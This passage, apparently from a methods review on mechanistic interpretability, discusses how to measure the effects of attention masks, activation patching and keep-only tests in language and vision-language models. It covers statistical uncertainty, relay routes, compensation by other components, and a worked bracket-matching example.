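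| Probability of the wrong answer | 0.05 → 0.35 | 0.03 → 0.02 |
| Absolute change in probability | −0.30 | −0.03 |
| Relative change in probability | −33% | −33% |
| Change in log probability | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| The same, divided by the size of the original log probability | −385% | −17% |
| Change in logit difference | −2.35 | 0 |
| Change in accuracy | None | None |

The effect is equal in the two cases when measured by relative probability, the metric of Geva and colleagues, or by the change in log probability. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* divides the change in log probability by the size of the original log probability. That calculation makes the effect in Model A look more than twenty times as large, only because Model A was more confident to begin with.

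The logit difference is the gap between the model's raw scores for the two answers, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In Model A, the mask moved probability from the correct answer to the wrong one. In Model B, both answers lost a third of their probability to other words, so the logit difference did not change. This suggests that the mask harmed Model B's ability to give any answer of the expected kind. Researchers who report only the logit difference would miss that damage, and those who report only the probability of the correct answer could mistake it for a loss of the specific fact.

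Accuracy is the easiest metric to interpret, but it misses changes too small to reverse an answer, and gains can cancel losses. *Back to the Question* (2026), which masks attention to distracting parts of images, therefore reports both the share of errors caused by distraction that the mask corrects and the share of previously correct answers that it makes wrong. The second rate directly measures side effects.

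Dividing by the baseline can mislead with other metrics too. In Llama-3.1-8B, Floro and Benedetto's mask reduced binding strength by 16.4% in the instruction-tuned version and by 14.5% in the base version. But the original strengths were 0.98 and 0.049, so the absolute reductions were about 0.16 and 0.007. The percentages support the claim that the same heads carry a similar share of the effect in both versions, but not that the mask changes the two models' behavior by a similar amount, so a reader also needs the baselines.

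A researcher can also test the metric itself. *How Language Models Process Negation* measures sensitivity to negation by comparing the scores of a chosen positive and negative answer. To check that the result was not due to chance, the study repeated the calculation 500 times per model with arbitrary pairs of words in place of those answers. The arbitrary pairs gave a larger average effect in fewer than 0.2% of cases.

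### Uncertainty and repeated testing

Interpretability studies often report a single number for each component. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that such estimates can be unstable and create unjustified confidence. Studies should at least report an interval around the effect, calculated from the comparison that the claim is about. With correct names, Khan and colleagues measured 90.3% accuracy without the mask and 90.0% with it, on 320 questions. Each figure has a 95% interval more than six points wide, so a real loss could go undetected if these were the only results reported. Comparing the two runs question by question gives a difference of −0.3 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 1.6, which is much better evidence that the mask did little harm.

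The interval also has to reflect the number of independent cases. Floro and Benedetto had 847 pairs of prompts, with an average of about 13 pairs for each cultural item. Pairs about the same item probably behave alike, so they averaged the results for each item and ran their tests on the 66 averages. Treating all the pairs as independent would have made the results look more certain than they were.

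The risk of chance findings in a sweep grows with the number of tests. If none of 448 heads had any effect, testing each at the usual 5% level would produce about 22 false positives. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.00011. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, but it misses many small real effects. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) used the correction for about 63 tests and describes it as too conservative for exploratory work.

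The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Floro and Benedetto used across their models, is less strict. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

It then accepts the first $k$ results. With $q = 0.05$, on average no more than about 5% of the accepted results should be false. This suits a sweep for candidates, as long as a later test on new data confirms them.

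The number of random controls limits how small a p-value can get. If a selected set of heads beats all $R$ random sets, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(R+1)$. With 20 draws that is 0.048, just below the 0.05 threshold for a single test. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* used 250 draws for two of its comparisons, which lowers the limit to 0.004. Passing a Bonferroni threshold for 448 heads would take almost 9,000 draws for each head, so it is usually more practical to use the sweep to pick a few candidates and run the large random control only on those.

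## When performance holds: other routes and compensation

Khan and colleagues' mask barely reduced the model's accuracy when the option names were correct, even though other versions of the questions showed that the model uses the names. The model could still answer without the names because it also had the descriptions.

A model may still use a representation even if performance holds under the mask. The information may move in a layer that the mask leaves open, pass through a third position, or exist elsewhere in the prompt. Other components may also compensate by changing what they contribute. Before considering these explanations, a researcher should check that the confidence interval is narrow enough to rule out a meaningful loss in performance.

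### Transfer in unmasked layers and through other positions

In *Back to the Question*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered questions about one image while the prompt also contained five irrelevant images. On 2,323 items, the model was right without the extra images and wrong with them. Blocking the last position from attending to the extra images in layers 9 to 17 corrected 3% of these errors, while blocking all text tokens from attending to them in the same layers corrected 47%. Most of the extra images' influence evidently passed through other text tokens, so a researcher who blocked only the direct connection would have missed it.

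Extending the text mask to all 28 layers raised the repair rate from 47% to 57%, so the narrower mask had also missed some layers that mattered. Masking only layers 0 to 8 repaired 8% to 33% of errors, depending on the benchmark, and masking only layers 18 to 27 repaired 5% to 13%. A wider mask covers such layers, but it can also do more incidental damage.

### A leak in two steps

A position that picks up information from the source and passes it on is a relay token. Abhinandan and colleagues use relay tokens to explain why their mask in Qwen3-VL-8B lowered accuracy only partway to chance. Suppose the prompt shows an image, asks "Is the adult chasing the child?" and ends with an instruction to answer yes or no. The mask stops the answer position from attending to the words of the question in all 36 layers. Their content can still get through:

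1. In an early layer, the question mark attends to "adult", "chasing" and "child", and attention heads add some of their content to its vector. The mask allows this because it restricts only the answer position.
2. The residual stream carries that content upward at the question mark.
3. In a later layer, the answer position attends to the question mark. The mask allows this too, because it covers only the words of the question.

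The words of the instruction can act as relays in the same way. In a model that reads from left to right, any position between the source and the reading position can be a relay, as long as the model has at least two attention layers.

Abhinandan and colleagues did not test the relay route separately. If guessing gives 50%, the model scored 8.8 points above chance with the question last, and the mask removed 5.6 of those points. The other 3.2 could have come through relays, but the model might also have got some answers right from the image alone.

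*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the original study of the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, gives better evidence that relays exist. To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to avoid the repeated name. Some heads at the second "John" attend to the first, or to the word after it, and add the position of the first "John" to the vector at the second. Later heads at the final "to" pick up that position from the second "John", without attending to the first. Altering the position information at the first step reduced the correct name's lead by at least 88% as much as altering it at the second step did. A mask that stops the final "to" from attending to the first "John" would leave this route open.

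The obvious remedy is to block the answer position from attending to the relay tokens as well. Abhinandan and colleagues tried this, but they describe the wider mask as less clean and use it only as supporting evidence. One difficulty is that the relay tokens have their own content, which in these prompts includes the instruction to answer yes or no and, when the question comes first, the entire image. If accuracy falls, the model may be missing the question, the instruction or the image.

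Blocking the first step of the indirect route instead of the last avoids part of this problem. The researcher stops the relay tokens from attending to the question, but lets the answer position attend to the relay tokens. The answer position can then still read the relay tokens' own content, although their vectors may change in other ways too. Together with the mask on the direct connection, this stops every later position from reading the question. If performance falls, the model needed something from the question, but the test doesn't show which route carried it.

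### Duplicate copies

The same content may also appear twice in the prompt. Abhinandan and colleagues improved their models' answers by stating the question both before and after the image. On one benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B answered every question correctly in 35.0% of question groups with this prompt, up from 27.0% with the question only before the image. In such a prompt, if the answer position is blocked from attending to one copy of the question, it can still attend to the other.

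Duplicate signals can be harder to spot when they take different forms. In GPT-2's name circuit, the heads at "to" pass on both the position of the repeated name and its identity. Each signal steers later heads away from that name, so removing one would leave the other.

If the researcher can find all the copies, the mask should cover them. The researcher can also make the copies conflict, as Khan and colleagues did by moving names onto the wrong descriptions. The model's answer then shows which copy it used.

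### Measuring redundancy with joint masks

To test whether two routes can replace each other, a researcher masks each one alone and then both together. If $\Delta_A$, $\Delta_B$ and $\Delta_{AB}$ are the resulting losses in performance, the interaction is

$$I_{AB} = \Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B$$

Suppose a model normally answers 90% of questions correctly. Route A connects the answer position directly to the source, and route B connects them through relay tokens.

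| Routes cut | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | – |
| A | 88% | 2 points |
| B | 87% | 3 points |
| A and B | 30% | 60 points |

The interaction is 60 − 2 − 3 = 55 points. Cutting A lowers performance by only 2 points while B is open, but by 57 points once B is closed. A researcher who ran only the single masks would have concluded that neither route matters much.

An interaction of zero means that the losses simply add up. A negative one usually means that one route depends on the other, so that cutting the second does little further harm. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative interactions in GPT-2 for all 36 pairs that combined a head detecting the repeated name with a head using that information. (The sign is the reverse of the one in their comparison of removal and restoration, where a positive value indicated AND.)

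Accuracy can show a large interaction even when neither route takes over from the other. Suppose the correct answer leads the wrong one by 3 points in the model's raw scores (logits), with each route adding 2 points to the lead and everything else subtracting 1. Cutting one route leaves a lead of 1, so the answer is still correct. Cutting both gives −1, so the answer is wrong. The logits show no interaction, because cutting both routes lowers the lead by 4 points, the sum of the two separate drops. Researchers should therefore calculate the interaction for the logit difference as well as for accuracy. A joint mask also cuts more connections than either single mask, so it needs a larger control mask.

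Testing routes in pairs can still miss redundancy. If any one of three routes is enough, cutting two of them doesn't lower performance, and every pairwise interaction is zero. Testing every combination of ten routes would take 1,023 masks.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, propose a cheaper search for attention heads. They remove a known set of heads $S$ and measure how much this increases the effect of removing each other head $u$:

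$$\text{growth}_u = E(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - E(u)$$

Here $E$ is the size of the change in the model's output. They prove that measurements of single components in the intact model may fail to distinguish an inactive backup from an irrelevant component. In GPT-2's name circuit, their growth score separated eight documented backup heads from the other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score based on the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40, below chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads and not to damage in general. A researcher could apply the same idea to masks by leaving route A cut and repeating the sweep over other connections.

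### Self-repair

Relay routes and duplicate copies exist before the researcher intervenes. In self-repair, other components contribute differently after an ablation, which preserves part of the behavior.

Wang and colleagues found an example while mapping the name circuit. Three attention heads, called name movers, copy the correct name to the output. Replacing all three heads' outputs with averages lowered the correct name's lead by only 5%. The researchers then looked for heads that directly influenced the output after this knockout, and labeled the eight strongest "backup name movers." Four of these closely resembled the name movers even before the knockout, while the others behaved differently. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, had made the model robust to missing parts.

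When Gong and colleagues repeated the knockout, the backups' direct contribution to the correct name's lead rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and the lead itself fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. They then removed the name movers again while holding the backups at their original outputs, which lowered the lead by another 0.57. This is direct evidence that the change in the backups helped preserve the answer.

The eight heads act as backups in different senses. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that one head's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers were gone. Another went from lowering the lead by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24, while three hardly changed.

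In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They ran 1,209 factual prompts and, one layer at a time, replaced the layer's output at the last position with its output from other prompts. They then measured how much each later layer directly raised or lowered the score of the model's original answer. In their examples, when they replaced an attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more than before, and late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less. For attention layers in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. Dropout cannot be the general explanation for compensation, because this model was trained without it.

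Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to individual heads and ordinary text in several families of models. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's score and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the ablated head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. On average, many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied widely between tokens. On some tokens, removing a head even improved the prediction.

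Part of this comes from layer normalization, which divides the final vector by a measure of its size before the model computes its scores. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so the division enlarges everything that remains. Let $S$ be the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it. If no other component responds, the score changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

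If the score is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02, the change is 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. More than a third of the head's contribution appears to have been repaired, although no other component changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization explains up to about 30%, which they describe in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of self-repair. They consider the figure a rough indication.

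Rushing and Nanda also found neurons that normally cancel part of an earlier head's contribution. If a head adds 1 to a score and later neurons respond by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect, but they differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

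### Compensation as a fixed opposing contribution

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that there is a single explanation. In their account, the components that seem to compensate already oppose the ablated component's signal in the intact model. Ablation reduces the signal and the opposition shrinks with it, so no component has to detect the damage or switch on.

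They tested this in four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, which judged whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner with the opposite answer and otherwise identical wording. They identified one or two core neurons in each model. Replacing these neurons' values with those from the partner statement reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 53% to 57%.

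Instead of only deleting this signal, they varied its strength, or dose. For a core neuron with activation $a(x)$ on the original statement and $a(x')$ on its partner, they set the activation to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the two activations and $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 inserts the partner's value. Suppose the activation is 4 on the original statement and 2 on its partner. Setting it to zero then corresponds to a dose of −3, which goes well beyond removing the signal and pushes the neuron far past its value for the opposite answer. Replacing the activation with a dataset average gives a dose near 0 on average, but not for every pair.

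At each dose, the researchers measured how much each later component $r$ (a neuron or another fixed direction in the weights) supported the correct answer. They fitted a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ is negative if the component opposes the core signal. For example, a component with an own contribution of 1 and a slope of −2 contributes −1 in the intact model, 1 when the signal is absent and 3 when it is reversed. If a researcher compared only the intact model with one ablation, the component would seem to compensate for the ablation, even though its rule for responding to the signal stayed the same.

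Of the 81 components that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 opposed the core signal and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at 0.5 and −0.5 fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach showed the same linear relationship, and all seven opposed the signal.

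Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they checked. This does not contradict Rushing and Nanda's figure of about 30%, because the two studies changed the models in different ways. Removing a head usually shortens the final vector, but swapping in a value from the opposite statement may not.

The straight lines are good evidence against a sudden switch in these components. Gong and colleagues found that the backups' response grew step by step as they removed more name movers, which is compatible with this. But the main experiments cover only one task and one answer position. Ahmad and colleagues also chose components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for components in general. The law applies only to doses between −1 and 1, and the response levels off beyond a full reversal.

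### What carries over to attention masks

These studies ablate heads, layers or neurons, not attention connections. Replacing a head's output removes everything the head contributes at that position, while cutting one of its connections removes only what it reads from one source.

Some of the compensation mechanisms should still apply. An attention mask changes the vector at the reading position, and every later component there receives the changed vector. If the vector becomes shorter, normalization will enlarge what remains. A later neuron that normally cancels part of the blocked information will have less to cancel. Later heads may also read the same source more strongly in an unmasked layer, which would combine compensation with an open route.

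These effects may differ considerably in size. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compares two interventions on heads that retrieve information from the text. When the researchers ablated the retrieval heads completely, the backup heads' direct contribution increased. When they removed only the retrieval heads' direct input to selected later heads, the backup heads' contribution stayed about the same or fell slightly. Heads that suppress copying, however, contributed more after the narrower cut. The narrower intervention cut paths between heads rather than attention between positions, but it shows that compensation for losing a whole component need not appear when researchers cut only one of its links.

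The 70% and 30% figures therefore can't be used to correct a masking result, and compensation has to be measured under the mask itself. The researcher can compare the contributions of later components with and without the mask, then repeat the masked run while holding the components that changed at their outputs from the unmasked run. If performance now falls, their changes were helping to preserve it. Holding every later component fixed would be a mistake because it would also block the model's normal use of the information. Holding only the changed components fixed can still create unusual combinations of activations, so the test needs a control that holds other components fixed instead.

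### Necessary, or normally used?

Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component with a large direct effect is irrelevant when other components fully make up for its removal, or important but compensated for. McGrath and colleagues similarly ask whether responsibility belongs to the attention layer that acts in the intact model or to the components that take over when that layer is removed.

A connection is not necessary, as defined here, if a backup keeps performance from falling when the connection is cut. This holds whether the backup was already active, became active after the cut, or stopped opposing the answer.

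A mask with no measurable effect supports only the conclusion that the model did not need the connection for this task, with these layers masked and everything else free to respond. The model may still use the connection when nothing is masked. For example, GPT-2's three name movers carry the correct name to the output on ordinary prompts, yet removing all three reduces that name's lead by only 5%. Showing that an attention connection is in regular use requires the stricter test, which holds its backups at their original outputs.

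## Testing sufficiency: keeping only some connections, and restoring activations

A knockout removes the claimed connections and leaves the rest of the model in place. A keep-only mask does the opposite, cutting every connection in a chosen set except the claimed ones. Activation patching starts from a run that gives the wrong answer and restores only the claimed activation. If the model still performs well under the mask, or performs well again after the patch, the part the researcher kept or restored was sufficient, given everything the test left untouched.

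### Keep-only masks

1. Choose the set of connections under study, such as all those through which the last position reads earlier ones.
2. Measure the score of the intact model, $f_{\text{full}}$, and the score with the whole set cut, $f_{\text{none}}$.
3. Cut everything in the set except the claimed connections and measure $f_{\text{keep}}$.
4. Repeat step 3 with other selections of the same size.

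The recovery is the share of the lost performance that the claimed connections preserve:

$$R_{\text{keep}} = \frac{f_{\text{keep}} - f_{\text{none}}}{f_{\text{full}} - f_{\text{none}}}$$

If accuracy is 90% in the intact model, 50% with the whole set of connections cut, and 86% with the claimed connections kept, the recovery is 36/40, or 0.9. If accuracy were 84% with the whole set cut, the same 86% would give a recovery of only 2/6, or 0.33.

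The size of the kept set matters too. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it more impressive to recover 80% of performance with 1% of a model's components than 90% with 10%. They add that a set that passes such a test may not be the smallest one that would.

In *Map the Flow*, Kim, Kim and Han (2025) applied keep-only masks to models that answer questions about videos. Their main model, a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT that they fine-tuned on video, receives eight frames as 1,152 tokens, followed by the question. They first ran knockouts on a task with two opposite options, such as putting on a jacket and taking it off. For each kind of connection, they kept the five-layer blocks in which a knockout lowered the answer's probability by more than 5% on average.

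In the main model, this left connections between frames in layers 6 to 15, from the question tokens to the video in layers 6 to 20, and from the last position to the question in layers 16 to 25. The last position could not attend to the video in any layer. The mask kept 10.8 million of 25.7 million connections, counting each permitted pair of positions once per layer. The table shows accuracy on TVBench, a set of video questions that depend on the order of events.

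| Model | Connections kept | Intact | Keep-only mask | Random mask of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 42% | 51.5% | 51.2% | 40.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 44% | 55.1% | 54.6% | 41.5% |
| Mini-InternVL-4B | 40% | 56.0% | 56.0% | 41.0% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 58% | 55.2% | 57.2% | 22.2% |

(The paper reports 37% for the 13B model, but its counts give 44%.) TVBench includes the task that Kim and colleagues used to choose the layers, so their second benchmark, TOMATO, is a fairer test. On TOMATO, the masks changed accuracy by −1.0 to +0.7 percentage points.

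The random masks are a weak control. In the five TVBench tasks that the paper describes, questions have two to four options, so guessing should score at least 25%. VideoLLaMA3 scored 22.2% with the random masks, which suggests that the scattered cuts stopped it from answering properly. Keeping equally long blocks of other layers would be a better comparison.

In the main model, knocking out attention between frames in layers 1 to 16 lowered accuracy by 18 to 61 points, depending on the task, on questions the model had previously answered correctly. Doing the same in layers 17 to 32 lowered accuracy by at most 1.7 points.

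### Template tokens in in-context learning

In *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024) had already tested both keeping and blocking attention to groups of tokens. They used prompts with four labeled examples and sorted the examples' tokens into template tokens such as "Article:" and "Answer:", stopwords such as punctuation and conjunctions, and content words. The model processed the examples normally, but the new item could attend only to certain groups. They called a group performance-critical if letting the new item attend to that group alone gave much higher accuracy than letting it attend to none, and if blocking only that group gave much lower accuracy than blocking none.

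Template tokens fit this definition best. The table shows average accuracy over six classification datasets.

| Model | No examples | Only template tokens readable | All readable | All but template tokens readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 36.0% | 67.3% | 70.7% | 37.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 53.3% | 71.4% | 73.6% | 40.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.5% | 79.2% | 80.2% | 57.3% |

In Llama 2 7B, the template tokens preserve 31.3 of the 34.7 points that the examples add, or 90%. Blocking attention to these tokens removes 32.8 points.

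However, the new item could always attend to the examples' labels, so the recovery comes from the template tokens and the labels together. A better baseline would let the new item attend only to the labels in the examples. That baseline could be well below the score without examples, because Llama 2 13B scored 14.1 points lower when the new item could attend to content words and labels than when it had no examples.

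The template tokens also carry information from the content words to the new item. When Bai and colleagues stopped the new item from attending to the content words, the first-generation Llama 7B scored 72.8%. When they deleted those words from the prompt, so that the template tokens could not attend to them either, it scored 54.9%.

For Gemma 3 4B, the template tokens were nearly sufficient but largely unnecessary. Across three datasets, the model averaged 85.6% with only those tokens readable and 81.4% with only the other tokens readable. Stopwords alone gave 80.4%, so either group was nearly enough, as in an OR gate.

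### Restoring an activation

To test whether the vector at "Music" carries the company's identity in "Beats Music is owned by", a researcher can patch it as follows:

1. Run the model on this clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that names another company in the same number of tokens, and record the probability of "Apple".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, replacing the vector at the end of the name in one layer with the saved vector from "Music".
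4. Compute the recovery:

$$R_{\text{patch}} = \frac{f_{\text{patched}} - f_{\text{corrupted}}}{f_{\text{clean}} - f_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the probability of "Apple" is 0.80 on the clean prompt, 0.05 on the corrupted one and 0.65 after patching, the recovery is 0.60/0.75, or 0.8.

Some patches give full recovery regardless of how the model works. After the last layer, the prediction head uses only the vector at the last position, so restoring that vector gives a recovery of 1 on any task. Restoring the vectors at all positions after any single layer also gives a recovery of 1, because the rest of the model uses only those vectors.

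A less obvious case arises once the last position has all the information it needs from earlier positions. Yan found that Llama-3-8B can add three-digit numbers without any attention after layer 17. Restoring the last position's vector after that layer should therefore recover almost all performance on these sums, even if later layers do nothing specific to addition.

A restored activation already reflects everything that produced it, as with the neuron in the "Nobel Peace" example, so full recovery in a late layer reveals little by itself. The layer where recovery first rises is more informative because it suggests when the information arrives at that position. A keep-only mask inserts no precomputed activations, so the model still has to compute its answer from the prompt.

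The logit difference can also produce a false recovery. Suppose the correct answer leads by 4 on the clean prompt and trails by 4 on the corrupted one. A patch that merely damages the model might bring the two scores closer, so that the correct answer trails by only 1. The formula gives 3/8, or 0.375, although the patch supplied nothing useful. Checking the two answers' scores separately reveals the problem.

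### Punctuation in three models

*Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested whether punctuation marks hold the information a model needs for simple reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma to answer "True", "False" or "Unknown" to prompts such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" One layer at a time, they either zeroed the vectors at the periods and the question mark, or kept only those and zeroed the rest. Zeroing a vector erases everything its position has accumulated up to that layer, so it is a harsher intervention than cutting attention connections.

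| Model | Layers where punctuation is sufficient | Layers where it is also necessary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7–11 | 7–11 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | First and last | First |
| Gemma 2B | 12, 15 and 17 | None |

Layers are numbered from zero, so GPT-2 meets both conditions in five of its 12 layers, DeepSeek in one of 24, and Gemma in none. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that a small model with a short context window may compress more information into punctuation. But the comparison cannot separate this explanation from others, because the three models also differ in architecture, and the fine-tuning updated all of GPT-2's weights but only small add-on matrices in the other two.

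Part of GPT-2's result may be trivial, as late patches are. The example prompts end with a question mark. If the model produces its answer at that position, keeping the vector there in the last layers preserves most of what the answer depends on. This would not explain why the periods alone are sufficient in layer 7, where the question mark's vector is zero. Later layers must then move information from the periods to the position where the model produces its answer.

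Keeping more tokens sometimes made GPT-2 perform worse. In layer 4, accuracy was high when the researchers kept only the question mark, but low when they kept everything except the periods, even though that set includes the question mark. With the periods still set to zero, accuracy fell as the researchers restored more of the other tokens. They suggest that the other tokens "dilute" the question mark.

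Similarly, in the template-token study, Llama 2 7B averaged 59.4% when the new item could attend only to stopwords and labels, but 37.9% when it could also attend to the content words. Newline characters count as both stopwords and template tokens, which complicates the comparison. Still, both results are reasons not to assume that if one set is sufficient, every larger set is too. A keep-only test removes competing signals along with irrelevant ones, so the kept set may do well only because the competing signals are gone.

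### Several sets of heads, each sufficient

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, used optimization to search for sufficient sets of attention heads. They multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, froze the model's weights, and trained only the gates to make the correct text more likely. A gate can end up near 1 because the task needs the head or because the head makes no difference. To tell these apart, they continued training twice from the same starting point, minimizing

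$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\ell,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell,h})$$

The first term measures performance on the task. The second pushes each gate slightly, using $\sigma^{-1}$, which increases with the gate's value. A positive $\lambda$ pushes the gates toward 1, producing $G^+$, and a negative $\lambda$ pushes them toward 0, producing $G^-$.

| Role of the head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Expected effect of removing it |
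|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | Performance falls |
| Interfering | Low | Low | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | No change |

The heads that stay active in $G^-$ are a learned version of a keep-only set. Nam and colleagues trained gates for four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using ten random seeds per task. On syntax questions, about 26% of heads were facilitating on average, but the set changed between runs. In Llama-3.1-8B, 68.5% of heads were facilitating in at least one run, and only 1.4% were facilitating in all ten.

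The sets of heads picked in different runs overlap more than chance would produce but are far from identical. If each run had picked an unrelated 26% of heads, about 95% would have appeared in at least one run and almost none in every run. If every run had picked the same heads, both figures would be 26%. The sets were more consistent for mathematics, where 25.3% of the same model's heads were facilitating in all ten runs and 75.0% in at least one.

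These results suggest that several sets of heads can each be enough for a task. A facilitating head is needed given the other gates in its run, but the intact model may have a substitute for it. Finding one sufficient set does not rule out others or establish which set the model relies on when every head is active.

### Is the path in normal use?

In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) object that a knockout measures how much performance drops without a path, but not whether the model uses that path during normal inference.

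One study examined two paths by which image information can reach the last position in Qwen3-VL-4B. The last position can attend to the image tokens directly, or the question tokens can attend to them first and pass the information on. The tasks were to recognize an object, to say where one object is relative to another, and to locate a single object in the image.

For patching, they paired two images that call for different answers to the same question. They ran the model on one image but replaced the question tokens' vectors in every layer with those from the other image's run. The image tokens then matched one answer and the question tokens the other. In separate runs, they cut one path at a time in all layers. The table compares the results.

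| Task | Images | Answers that followed the question tokens | Accuracy change, last position cut off from image | Accuracy change, question cut off from image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Synthetic | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition | Natural | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relative position | Synthetic | 98.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 |
| Relative position | Natural | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Location | Synthetic | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
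| Location | Natural | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

The two methods give consistent results for relative position and for location in natural images. On these tasks, the answers mostly followed the question tokens, and cutting those tokens off from the image did the most harm. Their results conflict for recognition, where nearly all answers followed the image tokens but cutting the direct path did no harm.

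A third test helps explain the disagreement. Salazar and colleagues replaced the image with random noise and inserted the question tokens' vectors from a run with the real image. The model then recognized the object in every synthetic case and in 81.9% of natural ones. The question tokens therefore hold enough information for the model to fall back on, even on a task where the answer normally depends on the image tokens.

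The same test shows how much the choice of recovery measure matters. For location in synthetic images, the recovery in the correct answer's probability was only 0.08, yet accuracy among the four permitted answers was 100%. In 399 of 400 cases, the model's top choice overall was "center", which was not one of the four.

Cutting the last position off from the question tokens lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points, even on relative position, where patching indicates that the answer comes through those tokens. The formatting tokens, which the mask left open, may have acted as relays, or the model may have switched to the direct path. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

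The objection to knockouts is sound, but paired patching is also an imperfect measure of normal use. It makes the image tokens and question tokens support different answers, which never happens in an ordinary run, and records which answer the model gives. If the model normally uses both but relies more on the image tokens, its answer could follow the image every time. Measuring probabilities as well as answers helps only partly, because when a model is almost certain of its answer, losing some support can leave the probability nearly unchanged. Logit differences would reveal the smaller contribution.

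Results from another model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, also complicate the idea of a fallback. Salazar and colleagues describe its patching results as broadly similar to Qwen's, except on location. Yet cutting the question tokens off from the image lowered its recognition of synthetic shapes from 100% to 24.5%, the same score as with no image at all. Cutting the direct path lowered it by only 0.5 points. Either the question tokens matter more in LLaVA than the patching results suggest, or the mask disrupted something besides the information about the shape. A control mask of similar size within the question could help distinguish these explanations.

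## A worked case: bracket-matching transformers

Sharma and colleagues applied most of these tests to the same small transformers. They trained the models on nested brackets, where a short program can calculate every relevant variable exactly. They concluded that the models encode several facts about the nesting but rely on only one of them. Masking supports half of this conclusion well, but the other half rests on a different technique, subspace removal.

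### The task

The strings come from the Dyck language, which contains every correctly nested string of brackets. At any point in a string, the brackets that are still open form a stack, with the most recently opened one on top. In "( [ ] { } )", the stack changes as follows.

| Position | Token | Depth | Top of the stack | Distance to matching opener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | ( at position 1 | – |
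| 2 | [ | 2 | [ at position 2 | – |
| 3 | ] | 1 | ( at position 1 | 1 |
| 4 | { | 2 | { at position 4 | – |
| 5 | } | 1 | ( at position 1 | 1 |
| 6 | ) | 0 | Empty | 5 |

Depth is the number of open brackets. A model that predicts the next token has to produce the final ")" from position 5, where the token is "}". That token does not reveal the answer, so position 5 also needs information about the type of bracket on top of the stack, which is at position 1.

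The base models handle 20 bracket types and a maximum nesting depth of 10. They have two layers, numbered 0 and 1, each with one attention head. Four harder versions use 20 to 40 types and maximum depths of 10 to 18. The main metric is long-distance accuracy, the share of correct predictions for closing brackets at least 10 positions after their openers. The base models score 98.2% to 100%, and the harder versions score at least 99.8%.

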